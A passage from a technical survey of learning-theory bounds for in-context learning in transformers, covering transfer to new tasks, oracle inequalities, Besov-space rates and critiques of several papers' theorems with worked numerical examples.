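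For noiseless linear tasks, the increase peaked when the number of examples was near $d$. Exact interpolation is then very sensitive to a wrong label, because the inputs barely determine $w$. Models trained with label noise were more stable, probably because the best predictor for noisy labels is ridge regression, which does not fit every label exactly.

The tests are harsher than the proof requires in one respect. In the martingale argument, the replacement example comes from the same task, so its label is consistent with the others. An exact solver with more than $d$ noiseless examples would not change its answer after such a replacement, but a single false label could make its answer badly wrong. However, the tests changed only the first example and did not search for the most damaging replacement.

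Another experiment compared training on all 40 positions of each prompt with training on only ten (1 to 10, 11 to 20, 21 to 30 or 31 to 40). Each model saw 6.4 million random linear tasks. The model trained on all positions learned to do regression, while the others failed even on the positions they had trained on. Li and colleagues present this as support for the theory, but going from 10 to 40 predictions per prompt improves a $1/\sqrt{nT}$ bound by a factor of two at most, which cannot account for the difference between success and failure. The test also used new tasks, and the theory does not predict this gain for them. Optimisation seems a more likely explanation, since the early positions are easier and may help the model learn the harder ones.

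### Prompts from a dynamical system

The argument requires independent randomness, but the examples themselves can be dependent. In the extension to dynamical systems, the prompt is a trajectory $x_{i+1}=h(x_i)+\text{noise}$, where the function $h$ is the task, and the model predicts the next state. The martingale now conditions on the noise terms one at a time, which are independent even though the states are not.

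Changing one noise term alters every later state, so the system itself has to forget. Li and colleagues assume that two trajectories with the same noise but different starting points are at most $Cq^k$ times their initial distance apart after $k$ steps, with $q<1$. They also adapt error stability to changes that affect several states, including the last one. The covering bound then holds with $K$ replaced by

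$$\bar K=\frac{2KC}{1-q}\left(\bar w+\frac{\bar x}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\bar w$ and $\bar x$ limit the size of the noise and the states. With $C=1$, $q=0.9$, $n=40$, noise up to 0.1 and states up to 1, $\bar K$ is about $5K$. For a system that forgets more slowly, with $q=0.99$ and noise up to 0.01, it is about $34K$. The theorem requires the prompt to show the full state, and it covers only the bound with a single cover, not the Dudley version.

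### New tasks

For a newly drawn task the task term comes back. When the training tasks are independent draws from one distribution, Li and colleagues prove

$$R(\hat f)-\inf_f R(f)\le\min_{\varepsilon\ge0}\left\{4K_\ell\,\varepsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N(\varepsilon)/\delta)}{T}}\right\}.$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to one average loss per task, so it needs no stability, and $n$ can enter the bound only through the covering number. Collecting $k$ prompts per task instead of one improves the multitask rate to $1/\sqrt{nkT}$ but doesn't change the transfer rate.

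In one experiment with $d=5$, ten examples and a single prompt per task, multitask and transfer risk were almost identical for $T$ between 2,000 and 50,000. With many prompts per task, the two risks differed, and the transfer risk depended more on $T/d^2$ than on model size.

Li and colleagues also relate the risk on a new task to the multitask risk by assuming *task diversity*. This assumption holds if, for any two algorithms, their difference in risk on the new task is at most $1/\nu$ times their average difference on the training tasks, plus $\epsilon$. The excess risk on the new task is then at most $1/\nu$ times the multitask excess risk, plus $2\epsilon$. However, the two algorithms could be one that has memorised the training tasks and least squares. The memoriser does at least as well on the training tasks and far worse on the new one, so $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as its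 disadvantage on the new task. Unless the class excludes memorisers, $\epsilon$ therefore still includes the difficulty of generalising to new tasks that the assumption was meant to remove.

A bound in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* contains both rates at once. Let $\lambda_n$ limit how much the predictions change, on average over positions, when one token moves by a unit distance. Let $a$ measure how strongly the task affects the distribution of the tokens, and $b$ how strongly earlier tokens affect later ones. For failure probabilities that are not too small, the gap on new tasks is at most of order

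$$\frac{\lambda_n\sqrt n\,\big(1+a\sqrt n+b\,n\big)}{\sqrt T},$$

apart from a power of $\log(1/\delta)$. If each example is one token, independent of the others given the task, then $b=0$. If the model is also stable, so that $\lambda_n$ is about $1/n$, the expression becomes $1/\sqrt{nT}+a/\sqrt T$. The part that does not shrink with $n$ is exactly the part that reflects differences between tasks. For transformers in general the paper expects only that $\lambda_n$ stays bounded, and in that case the bound grows with the length of the prompt.

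Adding training tasks cannot eliminate the in-context error. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* proves a lower bound on the average error with $n$ examples, and this bound applies to every rule learned from the training tasks.

### Other choices of sample

Some bounds start from a trained transformer and count the examples in a single prompt as the data. Ren and Liu (2024), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, do this for independent tokens. Shen, Wang and Xiang, in *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning of Transformers Under Non-I.I.D. Scenarios*, do it for dependent blocks of text. Other papers count pretraining data, in different units. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, count tokens, while Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative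 Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, count whole strings but get a result that also depends on string length.

| Bound | One sample | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, multitask | one example in a training prompt | excess risk on the training tasks |
| Li and colleagues, transfer | one prompt with its own task | excess risk on new tasks |
| Ren and Liu | one token in a single prompt | a loss defined by the attention layer |
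| Shen, Wang and Xiang | one block of text in a single prompt | expected loss on the query, given the prompt |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | one pretraining token | error in the predicted distribution |
| Henry and colleagues | one training string | chance of a wrong output on a longer string |

**Examples in one prompt.** Ren and Liu use a feature map $\phi$ with $\langle\phi(a),\phi(b)\rangle=\exp\langle a,b\rangle$. The softmax average over the prompt's tokens $h_i$ is then a linear function of the query's features, with weight matrix

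$$\widehat W=\frac1Z\sum_i (V_ah_i)\,\phi(K_ah_i)^\top,$$

where $Z$ is the softmax normaliser. One gradient step from zero on the loss $-\sum_i\langle V_ah_i,\,W\phi(K_ah_i)\rangle$ produces the same matrix, with a step size that depends on the query through $Z$. For matrices $W$ of bounded norm, they show that the expected loss of the best fit to $n$ tokens exceeds the smallest possible value by at most order $1/\sqrt n$.

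The loss measures how well $W$ maps each token's key to its value. It does not depend on the query's label or the pretraining tasks. If the value matrix were zero, the loss would be zero for every $W$ and the bound would hold, but the layer would output only zeros. So the $1/\sqrt n$ rate does not show that the answers to queries improve that fast.

Shen, Wang and Xiang build on the same gradient step but bound a general loss on the query, and they allow the blocks of text in the prompt to depend on one another. For $L$ layers, their bound is the average loss on the examples, plus terms of order $L/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, plus a discrepancy between the distributions of the examples and the query. The discrepancy does not shrink with $n$, so adding examples does not make up for drawing them from the wrong distribution.

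The term labelled the empirical loss consists of conditional expected losses, so nobody could compute it from the prompt alone. Another term, which can grow exponentially with depth, comes from approximating softmax by finitely many random features, which an ordinary transformer does not do. The stability part of the proof also assumes that the softmax normaliser grows in proportion to $n$ while each exponentiated score stays bounded, which again rules out heads that concentrate on one token in a long prompt.

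In the setting of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, each pretraining sequence has a hidden concept $z$, which serves as the task. A perfectly pretrained model predicts by averaging over concepts, weighted by their probability given the prompt. The probability this average assigns to a sequence of labels is at least any concept's prior probability times the probability that concept assigns to the labels. If there are $M$ equally likely concepts, taking logarithms and dividing by the number of examples $n$ shows that the model's average log loss exceeds that of the best concept by at most $(\log M)/n$. With 1,000 concepts and 40 examples, the bound is 0.17.

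That inequality holds for every sequence of labels, so the examples do not have to count as samples. Sampling matters only for the pretraining error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes argument to bound this error by a quantity that falls as the number of pretraining tokens grows. The number of tokens can replace the number of sequences only if the dependence within a sequence fades. When a concept stays fixed for a whole sequence, the dependence it creates does not fade, so even a long sequence gives information about only one concept.

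**Few long strings or many short ones.** Henry and colleagues study transformers with fixed numerical precision and no positional encoding. A student transformer has to fit the outputs of a teacher exactly, at every position of random strings. The student's error on longer strings is at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{b}{N_{\text{str}}\;a(k)},\qquad a(k)=\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(k,1/s)\ge C\big),$$

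where $N_{\text{str}}$ is the number of training strings, $k$ their maximum length and $s$ the number of letters in the alphabet. The quantity $b$ depends on the sizes of the two models and the confidence level. The error falls as $1/N_{\text{str}}$ rather than its square root because the data are noiseless and the student fits them perfectly.

The threshold $C$ is an upper bound on how many times the combined state of the student and teacher can change as they read a string. The state never returns to an earlier value. A string that is too short may end before the two models disagree. With two letters and $C=10$, $a(k)$ is about 0.001 at length 10 and 0.59 at length 20, so doubling the length cuts the required number of strings by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again cuts the number by less than a factor of two, so the total number of tokens increases.

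Henry and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for some targets and input distributions, so the trade-off is not just a product of the proof. They also trained ordinary 32-bit transformers on tasks such as detecting whether every letter of the alphabet has appeared. In tests on strings five times longer than those in training, the models often needed substantially fewer training strings when those strings were longer. The theorem gives no realistic numbers for such models, because any general threshold $C$ must grow at least in proportion to how many values the number format can represent, which is about four billion for 32 bits.

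Longer strings help here because each one is more informative, but each still counts as one sample. In-context regression has a similar threshold at $d$ examples. Noiseless prompts with fewer than $d$ examples never determine $w$, so no number of them can show how a model behaves on prompts that do.

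## Total error on new tasks: approximation, context length and number of tasks

Most of the bounds so far limit the pretraining error by $\sqrt{\text{entropy}/T}$, where $T$ is the number of pretraining tasks. With squared loss, the square root can usually be avoided. For an entropy of 100 and 10,000 tasks, this reduces the bound from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants. This matters for the total error on a new task because longer prompts and larger networks help little while the pretraining error is larger than the other error terms.

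### Why squared loss allows a faster rate

Let $f^\circ$ be the noiseless answer to the query, so that $y_{\text{query}}=f^\circ+\epsilon$. Suppose that predictions and noiseless answers lie in $[-B,B]$, and that the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and lies in $[-\sigma,\sigma]$. Write $r(f)=\mathbb E(f-f^\circ)^2$ for the error against the noiseless answer. On a single prompt, the loss of $f$ exceeds the loss of the perfect answer by

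$$(f-y_{\text{query}})^2-(f^\circ-y_{\text{query}})^2=(f-f^\circ)^2-2\epsilon\,(f-f^\circ).$$

This excess loss has mean $r(f)$. Its variance is at most $4(B^2+\sigma^2)\,r(f)$, because $|f-f^\circ|\le2B$ and the cross term averages to zero. So if a predictor is close to the truth, its excess loss is small on average and varies little from prompt to prompt. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use this small variance, since it depends only on the largest value the loss can take.

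Bernstein's inequality does use the variance. Take a class of $M$ predictors that includes $f^\circ$ itself. The empirical risk minimiser $\hat f$ has an average excess loss of at most zero on the training prompts, so $r(\hat f)$ can be no larger than the deviation between the two averages. Up to a smaller term, this gives

$$r(\hat f)\le\sqrt{\frac{8(B^2+\sigma^2)\,r(\hat f)\log M}{T}},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad r(\hat f)\le\frac{8(B^2+\sigma^2)\log M}{T}.$$

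The unknown error appears on both sides, and cancelling its square root removes the square root from the bound.

### When the perfect answer is out of reach

In-context learning breaks the assumption that $f^\circ$ belongs to the class. The noiseless answer depends on the hidden task, while a transformer sees only $n$ noisy examples of it. Kim and colleagues deal with this through an *oracle inequality*, which compares the trained predictor with the best member of its class:

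$$\mathbb E\,r(\hat f)\le2\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}r(f)+C\left(\frac{B^2+\sigma^2}{T}\log N(\varepsilon)+(B+\sigma)\,\varepsilon\right).$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant, $N(\varepsilon)$ is the covering number in the worst-case distance, and $\varepsilon$ is any tolerance at which the entropy is at least 1. Schmidt-Hieber proved the original lemma in 2020 for ordinary regression with Gaussian noise, and Hayakawa and Suzuki later repaired some flaws in the proof. Kim and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with bounded noise and again count each prompt as one sample.

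The factor 2 comes from the inequality $\sqrt{ab}\le a/4+b$. The deviation for a predictor $f$ is at most of order $\sqrt{r(f)\log N/T}$, so it is also at most $r(f)/4+b$, where $b$ is of order $\log N/T$. Applying this to $\hat f$ and to the best predictor $f^*$ gives

$$r(\hat f)\le r(f^*)+\tfrac14r(\hat f)+\tfrac14r(f^*)+2b,$$

and so $r(\hat f)\le\frac53r(f^*)+\frac83b$.

The oracle inequality needs some factor above 1 for classes in general. Suppose that labels are 0 or 1, that 1 has probability $\frac12+\frac1{2\sqrt T}$, and that the class contains only the two constant predictions 0 and 1. The empirical risk minimiser picks the more frequent label, which is the wrong choice about 16 per cent of the time and then raises the risk by $1/\sqrt T$. Its expected excess risk over the best member is therefore about $0.16/\sqrt T$, so no bound of order $1/T$ can hold for this excess. The oracle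 inequality still holds because both predictors have $r\approx\frac14$, so doubling the smaller value adds about $\frac14$, which is more than the excess.

For a class with $p$ parameters and entropy $p\log(C'/\varepsilon)$, choosing $\varepsilon=1/T$ gives a pretraining term of order $p\log(C'T)/T$. This agrees, up to the logarithm, with the $d^2/T$ found earlier for linear attention.

### Offset Rademacher complexity

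Li, Hu and colleagues reach the same rate by building the variance effect into the complexity measure. The penalty in their offset Rademacher complexity is proportional to the square of the function's value:

$$\mathbb E_\xi\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\xi_t\,g(u_t)-\beta\,g(u_t)^2\Big).$$

Doubling a function doubles its correlation with the random signs but quadruples its penalty, so for large functions the penalty exceeds the correlation. A function of size $s$ has a chance correlation of about $s/\sqrt T$ and a penalty of $\beta s^2$, so the correlation minus the penalty is at most of order $1/(\beta T)$.

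The finite-class argument confirms this with an exact constant. For one fixed function and any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E_\xi\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_t\big(\xi_tg(u_t)-\beta g(u_t)^2\big)\Big)\le\exp\Big(\big(\tfrac{\lambda^2}2-\lambda\beta\big)\sum_tg(u_t)^2\Big).$$

At $\lambda=2\beta$ the right side equals 1, however large the function is. Summing over $M$ functions and taking logarithms bounds the offset complexity by $\log M/(2\beta T)$. With $\log M=100$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\beta=\frac12$, the bound is again 0.01.

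The older method, *local Rademacher complexity*, measures the complexity of only the functions close to the best one. It relies on the *Bernstein condition*, which requires the variance of the excess loss to be at most a constant times its mean. Li, Hu and colleagues present offset Rademacher complexity as a way to avoid that condition, and state their theorem for any loss with bounded slope, including absolute loss.

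That is too general. A counterexample uses absolute loss, the labels from the coin example, and a class containing every constant prediction between 0 and 1, which a transformer produces when its input never varies. The empirical risk minimiser again outputs the more frequent label and has an expected excess risk of about $0.16/\sqrt T$, while the theorem's bound would be of order $\log T/T$. The theorem measures the complexity of the loss after averaging over the label noise, but training uses the noisy labels. The method is sound for squared loss, which has the variance property when the target is the true regression function, provided the bound allows for approximation error as the oracle inequality does.

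### A deep network followed by linear attention

The most developed calculation of all three errors is by Kim and colleagues. Their tasks are nonlinear functions of the form

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^\infty\beta_j\,\psi_j(x),$$

where the basis functions $\psi_j$ stay fixed and each task draws new random coefficients $\beta_j$. The model first applies a deep ReLU network $\phi$ to every input, which turns it into a vector of $N$ features. One linear-attention layer then makes the prediction:

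$$f(P)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^ny_k\,\phi(x_k)^\top\Gamma\,\phi(x_{\text{query}}),$$

clipped to $[-B,B]$. This is the one-layer model from the beginning with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. Pretraining has to find the features and the $N\times N$ matrix $\Gamma$, while the prompt supplies the coefficients.

To cover this class, suppose that no feature vector is longer than $b$. Labels are at most $B+\sigma$ in size. If $\Gamma$ changes by $\eta$ in spectral norm, the prediction therefore moves by at most $b^2(B+\sigma)\,\eta$. If instead every feature changes by at most $\eta$, a feature vector moves by at most $\sqrt N\,\eta$, and the prediction moves by at most a constant times $b\sqrt N\,\eta$. Covering the two parts separately gives the entropy lemma:

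$$\log N_{\text{transformer}}(\varepsilon)\lesssim N^2\log\frac{b^2}{\varepsilon}+\log N_{\text{network}}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{c\,b\sqrt N}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant.

The main application is to *Besov spaces*, broad families of functions that include the usual Hölder and Sobolev classes. The smoothness $\alpha$ plays roughly the role of a number of derivatives, and an index $p_{\mathrm B}$ controls how unevenly a function may spread its roughness. Kim and colleagues take $p_{\mathrm B}\ge2$ and $\alpha>d/p_{\mathrm B}$. The basis consists of B-splines, which are piecewise-polynomial bumps at different positions and scales. A small ReLU network of logarithmic depth can approximate each bump, so the entropy of the whole feature network is only about $N$, up to logarithms. The result, for $n$ at least of order $N\log N$, is

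$$\mathbb E\,r(\hat f)\lesssim\underbrace{N^{-2\alpha/d}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\frac{N\log N}{n}}_{\text{in-context}}+\underbrace{\frac{N^2\log N}{T}}_{\text{pretraining}}.$$

**Approximation.** $N$ bumps divide a $d$-dimensional cube into cells of side about $N^{-1/d}$. On each cell, a suitable polynomial approximates a function of smoothness $\alpha$ with an error of about the side length to the power $\alpha$, or $N^{-\alpha/d}$. The squared error is therefore about $N^{-2\alpha/d}$.

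**In-context error.** Estimating $N$ coefficients from $n$ noisy labels gives an error of about $N\sigma^2/n$. A further error of order $(N\log N)/n$ arises because $\Gamma$ is fixed after pretraining, whereas the sample covariance of the features differs from prompt to prompt. This second error remains even when the labels have no noise, because a single attention layer of this kind takes only one gradient step. It does not worsen the rate, since the total size of the coefficients is bounded, but it can account for most of the constant when the signal is much stronger than the noise.

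The $N^2$ in the pretraining error comes from the entries of $\Gamma$. The feature network alone would contribute only about $N/T$, so Kim and colleagues suggest that low-rank attention matrices could reduce the number of tasks required.

For $\alpha=d=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, ten features balance the first two terms at 0.01 each, ignoring logarithms. The pretraining term is then $100/T$, so 10,000 tasks bring it to 0.01 as well. With the slower square-root rate, the pretraining term would be $10/\sqrt T$, and reaching 0.01 would require a million tasks.

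In general the balance is at $N=n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$, and the pretraining term is no larger than the others if

$$T\gtrsim n^{(2\alpha+2d)/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

The error then falls as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, up to a logarithm. This is the *minimax rate*, the best worst-case rate that any method can achieve from $n$ examples of a function in the class. Longer prompts reduce the error at this rate only if the number of tasks grows faster than the prompt length. In the example, making prompts ten times longer requires about 22 times as many tasks. If tasks are scarce, it is better to use fewer features, and the error falls only as $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+d)}$ however long the prompts are.

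The minimax rate worsens quickly as the dimension $d$ grows. For $\alpha=1$ and $d=10$ it is $n^{-1/6}$, so an error of 0.01 needs about $10^{12}$ examples. Kim and colleagues also treat functions whose smoothness $\alpha_i$ differs between coordinates. The rate is then $n^{-2\tilde\alpha/(2\tilde\alpha+1)}$, where $\tilde\alpha=(\sum_i1/\alpha_i)^{-1}$. If two of ten coordinates have smoothness 1 and the other eight have smoothness 100, the rate improves from $n^{-1/6}$ to about $n^{-0.49}$.

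### When pretraining has to discover the basis

B-splines are a standard basis, so someone who knows that the tasks lie in a Besov space could fit splines to each prompt and reach the minimax rate without pretraining. The lower bound in this case is therefore $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, with no dependence on $T$. Kim and colleagues' condition on $T$ is sufficient for their transformer, but it does not establish how many tasks the problem itself requires.

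Pretraining has a more important job when the basis is unknown and rough. Suppose that the $\psi_j$ have only smoothness $\tau<\alpha$, while the coefficients decay as quickly as before. Without knowledge of the basis, the best rate from a single prompt is $n^{-2\tau/(2\tau+d)}$. A sufficiently pretrained transformer still reaches $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ up to a logarithm, because it has the basis in its weights. The cost appears in the pretraining term, since the network now has to be large enough to represent $N$ arbitrary rough functions:

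$$\frac{N^{1+\alpha/\tau+d/\tau}\log^3N}{T}.$$

With $d=1$, $\alpha=2$, $\tau=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the error without pretraining is about 0.01 and the error with enough pretraining is about 0.004, leaving out constants and logarithms. Getting there takes around 63,000 tasks according to the upper bound. Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that uses the training prompts and the new prompt:

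$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}+(nT)^{-2\tau/(2\tau+d)}.$$

With only a few tasks, the second term dominates, so no method can reach the faster rate. The second term drops below the first once $T$ exceeds $n^{(\alpha-\tau)d/((2\alpha+d)\tau)}$, which is about 4 in this example. The number of tasks needed to reach the faster rate is therefore between about 4 and 63,000.

Part of this discrepancy arises because the lower bound allows for all $nT$ training examples to provide information about the shared basis, while the upper bound counts only the $T$ prompts. Kim and colleagues leave open whether any method attains the lower bound.

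### Functions that are rough in different places

For $p_{\mathrm B}<2$ a function may be smooth almost everywhere and very rough in a few small regions, which can differ from task to task. An adaptive method looks at the data and places its fine bumps where the function needs them. The model of Kim and colleagues cannot, because its $N$ features are the same for every prompt and the prediction is a linear combination of them. The best squared approximation error with any fixed set of $N$ features is then of order

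$$N^{-2\alpha/d+2(1/p_{\mathrm B}-1/2)}$$

instead of $N^{-2\alpha/d}$. For $d=1$, $\alpha=2$ and $p_{\mathrm B}=1$, balancing this against $N/n$ gives $n^{-3/4}$, while the minimax rate is $n^{-4/5}$.

Kim and colleagues say the limit applies to in-context learning and to any other meta-learning method (one that learns from many tasks how to learn a new one), arguing that these methods cannot update their representation at inference. This seems too strong, because the limit applies to fixed features combined linearly, and a transformer with several attention layers need not work that way. Wavelet thresholding, for example, is adaptive but is still a fixed function of the prompt, so a transformer could in principle carry it out without changing any weights. Bai and colleagues have already constructed a transformer for sparse regression that selects relevant coefficients in context.

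### Other nonlinear task families

Later papers keep the same three-part structure and change the tasks or the architecture. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) brings several of these results together. The table omits logarithms and most constants. In the second row, $d$ is the dimension of the manifold the inputs lie on; elsewhere it is the dimension of the inputs.

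| Source | Tasks | Architecture in the proof | Terms in $n$ | Term in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Besov functions, smoothness $\alpha$ | deep ReLU network, one linear-attention layer | $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ | $n^{2d/(2\alpha+d)}/T$ |
| *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* | Hölder functions on a manifold, $\alpha\le1$ | softmax attention as a kernel method | $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ | $n/\sqrt T$ |
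| Shen and colleagues | linear functions with weights in a shared $k$-dimensional subspace | two layers, one head | $k/n$ | $d/\sqrt T$ |
| Shen and colleagues | Hölder functions of $k$ shared directions, $\alpha\le1$ | four layers, $n$ heads | $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+k)}$ | $nd^2/\sqrt T$ |
| *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* | functions within $\delta$ of a polynomial | ReLU attention, then one linear layer; heads proportional to $n$ | $1/n+\delta^2$ | $\sqrt{n/T}$ |
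| Shi and colleagues | Hölder task families of intrinsic dimension $d_f$ | three softmax layers | $n^{-1/3}$ | $(n^2/T)^{2/(q+2)}$ |
| *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* | functions on a mixture of manifolds | softmax layers, logarithmic depth | average over the manifolds | negligible for large enough $T$ |

**Learning which directions matter.** In Shen and colleagues' nonlinear family, every task has the form $g(U^\top x)$, where $U$ picks out $k$ directions shared by all tasks and $g$ changes from task to task. Their transformer predicts with a weighted average of the labels in the prompt, giving example $i$ a softmax weight proportional to $\exp(-\|U^\top(x_{\text{query}}-x_i)\|^2/h^2)$, where $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weights depend only on distance along the shared directions, so the rate depends on $k$ instead of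 the input dimension $d$.

Trained transformers show signs of this. With five-dimensional inputs, two relevant directions and 16 examples per prompt, the attention scores in the last layer had an average correlation of 0.76 with these weights, compared with 0.39 for weights that treated all directions alike. But for tasks that were linear in two shared directions, the weights for least squares and the Gaussian weights above fitted almost equally well (0.66 and 0.64), so we cannot tell from the scores which of the two procedures the model used.

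The pretraining term $nd^2/\sqrt T$ is larger than the proof requires. The network has about $nd^2$ weights, and Dudley's integral takes the square root of the entropy, which gives $d\sqrt{n/T}$. For bounded noise, the oracle inequality would give a faster rate, $nd^2/T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $d=5$ and $n=1{,}000$, reducing the pretraining term to 0.01 takes about $6\times10^{12}$ tasks under the stated formula, $2.5\times10^8$ under the corrected one and $2.5\times10^6$ under the faster rate.

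*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* uses attention layers, rather than a separate network, to compute the features. The early attention layers multiply entries of the prompt together to build the powers $1,x,x^2,\dots$ exactly. A final linear-attention layer then performs approximate least squares on these powers. The error $\delta^2$ from tasks that are only approximately polynomial does not decrease as $n$ or $T$ grows.

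The pretraining term has a factor of $\sqrt n$ because the construction uses more heads for longer prompts. The paper describes this as almost certainly wasteful, and in its experiments a fixed number of heads gave similar scaling. The error in the experiments also fell as $1/T$, faster than the proved $1/\sqrt T$. The labels in these experiments are bounded and noiseless, so the oracle inequality applies and predicts the faster rate.

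The constant multiplying $1/n$ can be large. It contains the inverse square of the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix and the sixth power of the largest feature length. When the features are the powers of $x$ up to $x^4$, with $x$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, that eigenvalue is about 0.0033, and the two factors together multiply $1/n$ by more than ten million.

**Storing a cover in the weights.** Shi and colleagues use a covering number to build the predictor as well as to bound its error. They assume that about $\varepsilon^{-d_f}$ functions are enough to cover the whole family of tasks to within $\varepsilon$. The constructed transformer stores such a cover in its weights. It compares the prompt's examples with every stored function, gives high softmax weight to those that fit, and averages their values at the query. The prompt then only has to identify the task within a known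 family. For some accuracy $\varepsilon$ that depends on the size of the network, the error is at most of order

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{\varepsilon^{-4}}{n}+\frac{n^2\varepsilon^{-q}}{T},\qquad q=d_f+\frac{3d_x}{\alpha},$$

up to logarithms, where $d_x$ is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. With enough tasks, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives $n^{-1/3}$ in any dimension.

The $n^{-1/3}$ rate beats the ordinary $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d_x)}$ rate only when $d_x>4\alpha$, so the older bounds are better for low-dimensional inputs. The number of tasks required is also a serious obstacle. With $d_f=2$, $d_x=5$ and $\alpha=1$, reaching the $n^{-1/3}$ rate takes about $n^{5.2}$ tasks, or $3\times10^{15}$ for $n=1{,}000$. The error would then be about 0.10, compared with 0.14 for ordinary nonparametric regression.

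Shi and colleagues also list a 2026 result by Ching and colleagues with a pretraining term of only $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. The transformer in that result performs local polynomial regression with about $\log n$ parameters, so there is very little left to learn in pretraining. A transformer with a prescribed procedure needs few pretraining tasks, but it cannot exploit structure that its designer did not know about.

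**Mixtures of manifolds.** *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* allows the inputs to come from several curved surfaces with different dimensions $d_k$, smoothness levels $\alpha_k$ and shares $\pi_k$ of the data. A query on surface $k$ benefits only from the roughly $n\pi_k$ examples on the same surface. The in-context term is therefore

$$\sum_k\pi_k\,(n\pi_k)^{-2\alpha_k/(2\alpha_k+d_k)}.$$

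Suppose that $n=10{,}000$ and $\alpha_k=1$, with 90 per cent of the data on a curve and 10 per cent on a four-dimensional surface. The curve contributes 0.002 to the error and the surface 0.010, so most of the error comes from the tenth of the queries that lie on the surface. Treating all the data as four-dimensional would give an error of 0.046.

The full bound is the sum of the in-context error, the approximation error, the error from finitely many tasks, and an optimisation tolerance. The tolerance allows for a model whose empirical risk is slightly above the minimum, but the argument does not guarantee that gradient descent comes within this tolerance of the minimum.

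### The error that more pretraining cannot remove

The bounds above mix the in-context error with the choice of architecture. The earlier split around the Bayes predictor $f_{\text{Bayes}}(P)$, the average noiseless answer given the prompt, keeps them apart. With its approximation and pretraining errors combined into one term, it reads, for any predictor $f$ that uses only the prompt,

$$r(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big(f(P)-f_{\text{Bayes}}(P)\big)^2}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f^\circ\,|\,P\big)}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

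The cross term is zero because $f^\circ-f_{\text{Bayes}}$ has mean zero given the prompt. Shi and colleagues credit this decomposition of in-context risk to the Bayesian framework of Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), which also gives finite-sample bounds on the Bayes gap. The posterior variance is the in-context error, and it depends only on the distribution of tasks and the examples in the prompt.

Suppose each task is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the prompt contains 40 measurements of it with noise of variance 1. The posterior variance is $1/41$, or about 0.0244. A model that predicts the average of the measurements has an error of $1/40$, so its Bayes gap is only about 0.0006. Pretraining could improve this model only by training it to shrink the average slightly towards zero.

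The split also improves the oracle inequality. In the form used by Kim and colleagues, the factor 2 multiplies the whole error of the best transformer, including the posterior variance. The bound therefore stays at twice the posterior variance or more even with unlimited tasks and a perfect architecture. We can instead take $f_{\text{Bayes}}$ as the target and treat $y_{\text{query}}-f_{\text{Bayes}}(P)$ as the noise. This noise has mean zero given the prompt and is at most $2B+\sigma$ in size, so the same proof works. It gives

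$$\mathbb E\,r(\hat f)\le\text{posterior variance}+2\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}(\text{Bayes gap of }f)+O\!\left(\frac{\text{entropy}}T+\varepsilon\right),$$

where the last term hides constants that depend on $B$ and $\sigma$. The posterior variance now counts only once.

How much pretraining helps depends on which of the three error terms is large. In the example with $\alpha=d=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, if we choose the best number of features for each $T$ and ignore constants and logarithms, the terms add up to 0.070 with 1,000 tasks, 0.029 with 10,000, and 0.019 with either a million or unlimited tasks. With prompts of 10,000 examples, the total for unlimited tasks would fall to about 0.004.

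An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows the opposite case. Their tasks were noiseless quadratic functions of five variables. The full family has 21 unknown coefficients, but one transformer trained on a hidden two-dimensional subfamily. The table gives the squared error on new tasks from the subfamily.

| Examples | Trained on the subfamily | Trained on the full family | Ridge regression with 21 coefficients |
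|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

The transformer that had learned the subfamily did better with four examples than ridge regression did with 16. But a predictor that knew the two basis functions could almost always recover both coefficients exactly from two noiseless examples, so the posterior variance is zero in every row. All of the 0.016 error at 20 examples is therefore Bayes gap, which better pretraining or a better architecture could in principle remove.

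## Assumptions about task distributions, heavy tails and training

Every guarantee for new tasks so far assumes that those tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The proofs also assume that the data have light tails, that training finds the empirical risk minimiser, and that the limits on the weights were set before training. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, and the effect on a guarantee ranges from negligible to invalidating it completely.

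### Test tasks with a different covariance

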